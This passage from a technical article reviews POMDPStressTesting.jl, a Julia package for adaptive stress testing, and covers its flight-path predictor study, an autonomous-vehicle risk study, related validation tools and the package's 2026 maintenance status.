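For each turn, the predictor gives the length of the arc. The team compared this with the length they calculated from the turn's angle and radius. With a failure threshold of 10 feet for the difference, the miss distance was:

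d = 100 · log(10 ft / largest discrepancy)

For example, a discrepancy of 3 nautical miles gives about −751 (author's calculation). The team also looked at three other kinds of failure, such as gaps between consecutive pieces of the path, but Moss writes in his thesis that these were inadequate.

Each method ran the predictor 5,000 times. As another baseline, the team sampled routes from a database of real airways and airport procedures, which the developers already used for testing.

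| Method | Failures | Run of first failure | Average miss distance | Lowest miss distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 4,394 | 61 | −923 | −1,148 |
| Cross-entropy method | 24 | 249 | 626 | −1,077 |
| Direct Monte Carlo | 5 | 128 | 407 | −1,128 |
| Real route database | 0 | none | 560 | 411 |

Tree search made the predictor fail in 88 per cent of its runs, against 0.1 per cent for direct Monte Carlo. Many of the failures came from two identical waypoints in a row, so the higher rate doesn't mean that tree search found hundreds of times as many faults. If the harmless runs had the same average miss distance under both methods, the tree search failures averaged a miss distance of about −1,107, close to the lowest value of −1,148 (author's calculation). This also suggests that the search mostly repeated one kind of failure.

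It found some failures that the other methods missed, in which the waypoints were close together but not identical. In one example they were 486 feet apart, and the predicted turn continued for about 3 nautical miles past its intended end. Duplicate waypoints don't always cause a failure. According to Moss, whether they do also depends on how the surrounding waypoints are arranged.

The miss distances, converted back into lengths, show why the search was difficult at first. The largest discrepancy on a real route was about 2 inches, while the largest in the tree search was about 159 nautical miles, more than half the distance from San Francisco to Los Angeles (author's calculations). If discrepancies are usually either tiny or enormous, a run with a slightly larger discrepancy isn't necessarily closer to a failure. Moss and colleagues call the miss distance a noisy measure. They found that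 tree search behaved much like direct Monte Carlo until about run 500, then exploited the failures it had already found.

Direct Monte Carlo's worst failure, at about 130 nautical miles, was nearly as severe (author's calculation). The team used only one initial random seed, so the tree search could have found its first failure earlier by luck.

The flight plans were also unusual. Twelve legs of 50 nautical miles add up to about twice the direct distance, and the published example fails about 150 nautical miles from San Francisco, over the Pacific (author's calculations). A "likely" failure here is likely under the expert's distributions, which may be very different from the plans airlines file. The predictor should still handle such plans or reject them, so the failures are useful to its developers.

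Nobody has shown what the failures would do to a flight. Moss and colleagues say that finding out would require running each one through the full flight management system with a model of the aircraft. The engineers received the failures as input files they could replay. By May 2021 the method was in use during development, alongside the requirements-based tests for certification. There appears to be no published account of whether the engineers changed the software as a result.

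### Were the failures more likely?

The study also compares how likely each method's failures were, using a "relative log-likelihood": the mean log-likelihood of a method's failures divided by the mean for direct Monte Carlo. Moss and colleagues interpret a value above 1 as more likely. They report 1.0 for direct Monte Carlo, 13.1 for tree search and 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁶¹ for the cross-entropy method.

The ratio's definition doesn't match its interpretation. When log-likelihoods are negative, as they are here, a ratio above 1 means the outcome in the numerator is less likely. For example, −300 divided by −240 is 1.25, and −300 is the lower log-likelihood.

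The mistake is probably in the definition. A plot in the study shows the log-likelihoods of the failures from tree search and the cross-entropy method on a scale from −700 to −200. The ratio of two numbers in that range is at most 3.5, so ratios of log-likelihoods couldn't be as far apart as 13.1 and 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁶¹. Ratios of ordinary likelihoods could be, since the two figures' logarithms are about 2.6 and −369, and the difference of 372 fits within the plot's scale (author's calculations). Moss repeats the definition and the figures in his thesis without correcting them.

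On this reading, tree search's failures were 13 times as likely as direct Monte Carlo's, a small difference for flight plans made of 48 random numbers, four for each waypoint. The log-likelihood of a random plan has a standard deviation of 4.9, so the average over five Monte Carlo failures is uncertain by about 2.2, if failing plans vary as much as others. Tree search's advantage of 2.6 in log-likelihood could therefore easily be chance (author's calculations). Little or no real improvement would not be surprising, since the episodic reward gave much more weight to severity than to likelihood.

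The failures the cross-entropy method found were clearly less likely. But the team started its search from a distribution with an average leg of 1 nautical mile instead of 50, which already favoured improbable plans.

### The autonomous-vehicle risk study

From September 2020 to June 2021, another Stanford group used the package to compare the risk of driving models, with sponsorship from the US insurer Allstate. Moss and colleagues tested three models in a two-dimensional simulator. The intelligent driver model (IDM) and the Princeton model are simple models of how a car follows the one ahead. The third model used model predictive control (MPC), which plans a short time ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again.

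The six scenarios came from a US government classification of situations that often lead to crashes. The solver controlled errors in the positions and speeds that the vehicles perceived.

The group first compared tree search with random search on the IDM, using 1,000 runs for each of five random seeds. The table gives averages over the seeds. The log-likelihoods are for the most likely failure found, and some are positive because they are logarithms of probability densities, which can exceed 1.

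| Scenario | Failure rate, random | Failure rate, tree search | Log-likelihood, random | Log-likelihood, tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway merging | 0.16% | 10.1% | −10,080 | −128 |
| Crossing an intersection | 0.54% | 34.1% | −740 | −207 |
| Stopped car on a highway | 2.2% | 8.6% | 1.20 | 1.18 |
| Head-on turn at a T-junction | 3.2% | 17.1% | −24 | −33 |
| Left turn at a T-junction | 10.6% | 74.9% | −102 | −45 |
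| Pedestrian crossing | 18.9% | 69.7% | −1.59 | −0.01 |

Tree search had a higher failure rate than random search in all six scenarios and found a more likely failure in four. Its biggest gains in likelihood were in the two scenarios where random search rarely found a collision, which is where a tester most needs help. But the results varied a lot between seeds. In highway merging, the failure rate of 10.1 per cent had a standard deviation of 15.9 percentage points.

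To make the search more efficient, the group then trained a neural network with proximal policy optimization and used it to choose the events in tree search's rollouts, which are normally random. In the scenario with a stopped car, this raised the failure rate from 7.5 per cent to between 98 and 100 per cent, but the most likely failure it found was no more likely than before. The network on its own also caused collisions in 97 to 99 per cent of runs, but even its most likely failures were far less likely than the best from ordinary tree search, with log-likelihoods between −155 and −791 compared with 0.72.

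In *Predictive Risk for Efficient Black-Box Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, a course project from the same spring, Moss (2021) had a similar result. He trained simple classifiers to predict a collision from the distance to the other car and the closing speed, then added the prediction to the reward. In a version of the scenario where 0.4 per cent of ordinary search runs ended in a collision, classifiers trained on three collisions raised the rate to between 11 and 15 per cent. The best log-likelihood rose from 8.6 to between 9.0 and 9.4, a change no larger than the variation between seeds.

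### From collisions to a risk score

Moss and colleagues measured risk by using the closing speed at each collision as its severity. They calculated the mean and highest closing speeds, along with two measures from finance. Value at risk is the speed that only a chosen share of the collisions, such as the worst 20 per cent, exceed. Conditional value at risk is the average speed within that share.

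They combined these four numbers with three from the search itself: the failure rate, how soon the first failure appeared, and the likelihood of the most likely failure. They plotted all seven on a polar chart and used the enclosed area as the risk score. The table shows the results for all six scenarios, with speeds in the simulator's units.

| Driving model | Failure rate | Mean closing speed | Conditional value at risk | Score with search measures weighted by 10 | Score with equal weights |
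|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 87.7% | 1.05 | 1.39 | 74.3 | 13.2 |
| Princeton | 71.6% | 0.93 | 1.17 | 48.5 | 10.1 |
| MPC | 33.1% | 2.46 | 4.06 | 39.0 | 22.9 |

The MPC model crashed least often but at the highest speeds. It had the lowest risk score under one set of weights and the highest under the other. The group left this model untuned to provide such a contrast, and argues that developers or policymakers should choose the weights.

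Better weights wouldn't fix the score's other problems. The area on a polar chart depends on which measures are next to each other, so reordering them can change the score. The group acknowledges that the search biases the failure rate, but the search also biases the costs, because a different solver could find a different mix of slow and fast collisions, so an insurer couldn't use these figures to predict claims.

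### The CARLA simulator and the lunar rover

The group also began connecting the package to CARLA, an open-source 3D driving simulator with realistic sensors. In a 2021 report, they called this work preliminary and showed one failure, in which a car hits a cyclist after errors in the cyclist's perceived position and speed.

Moss (2022) continued the work in a talk, *An Efficient Framework for Modular Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment (MAVRA)*, comparing two driving systems in CARLA, World on Rails and NEAT, which use neural networks to drive from camera images. By then, users could choose from several search methods, including AST, random noise and the cross-entropy method. The results were preliminary, and they aren't clear evidence for AST because Moss doesn't say in the talk which method produced them.

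Anyone who wants to repeat the driving work may have trouble installing the software. Julia Packages' *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment Framework* warns that the software doesn't work with some Python versions, such as 3.9, and suggests going back to 3.7.5.

In his 2021 paper on the package, Moss also mentions ongoing research on failure scenarios for autonomous lunar rovers. No such study appears to have been published. The research may have concerned the planning software for VIPER, a NASA rover designed to look for water near the Moon's south pole. In his thesis, Moss thanks Edward Balaban of NASA for the chance to work on a decision-making system for a high-profile mission, and Balaban later led the paper on VIPER's planner, *SHERPA* (Balaban, Booth and colleagues, 2025). The planner is written in Julia, supports POMDPs.jl and uses an open-source Julia version of Monte Carlo tree search.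 It has helped to choose the rover's landing site and plan its mission.

### Other tools for the same job

Besides Lee's AdaptiveStressTesting.jl and falsification tools such as S-TaLiRo, engineers could already use a Python package for AST, the AST Toolbox.

Moss considers the AST Toolbox the closest to his own package, and he contributed to it. AST Toolbox's *Usage* explains that the Toolbox turns a simulator into an environment for gym, a standard Python interface for reinforcement learning, so that existing learning software can run on it. The user has to define the reward, whereas Moss's package supplies a default.

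Moss says he wrote a new package entirely in Julia for better performance and access to the POMDPs.jl ecosystem, but he gives no timings to support the performance claim. A faster language would help most with a simple, fast simulator. In the flight study, running the predictor took a lot of computation, so reducing the number of runs mattered more than the speed of the search code.

Moss writes in his thesis that Julia code can look very similar to a paper's pseudocode. He released the package under the MIT licence, which lets companies use and modify it freely. He argues that open-source code makes results easier to reproduce, and that developers should collaborate on validation instead of competing, because everyone benefits from safer systems.

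NASA has its own Julia package for AST, AdaStress, which comes with its own solvers and tools for analysis and visualisation. Like Moss's package, it can control a simulator through random seeds or by choosing the random values directly. AdaStress calls the first type of simulation "black-box" and the second "gray-box", but Moss uses black and gray to describe the system under test and its environment, so a user who moves between the packages could easily confuse the terms.

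NASA was still presenting AdaStress in 2025. Agogino's *AI Verification Tools* recommends it for systems that are too complex for formal verification and have too many possible inputs for random testing, and includes a case study in which AdaStress found previously unknown failure conditions.

### The package in 2026

Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source software, recorded the following in spring 2026:

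| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Latest registered version | 1.0.1, more than four years old |
| Last code push | 6 February 2024 |
| Commits in the past year | 0 |
| Registered packages that depend on it | 0 |
| Downloads in the last month | 1 |
| GitHub stars | 16 |
| Open issues | 7 |

Moss wrote 166 of the 168 commits, so the package has depended almost entirely on him. The figures probably miss some users, because the service lists no dependent packages or repositories even though the driving study's RiskSimulator.jl is built on the package. Even so, there is little sign of an active community.

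Moss's former laboratory still works on validation in Julia, with a wider set of tools. JuliaCon's *Algorithms for Validation of Dynamical Systems* (2025) describes a talk by one of its PhD students, based on a new textbook that Moss's thesis adviser, Mykel Kochenderfer, wrote with others. The example is a controller meant to keep two aircraft from colliding despite errors in its observations. Lee and his co-workers first used AST on a similar problem.

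The talk covers finding rare failures, estimating their probability, and calculating every state a system could reach when the noise stays within set limits. POMDPStressTesting.jl doesn't do the last two. The talk's description lists four Julia packages for this work, SignalTemporalLogic.jl, NonlinearSolve.jl, Turing.jl and LazySets.jl, but not POMDPStressTesting.jl.
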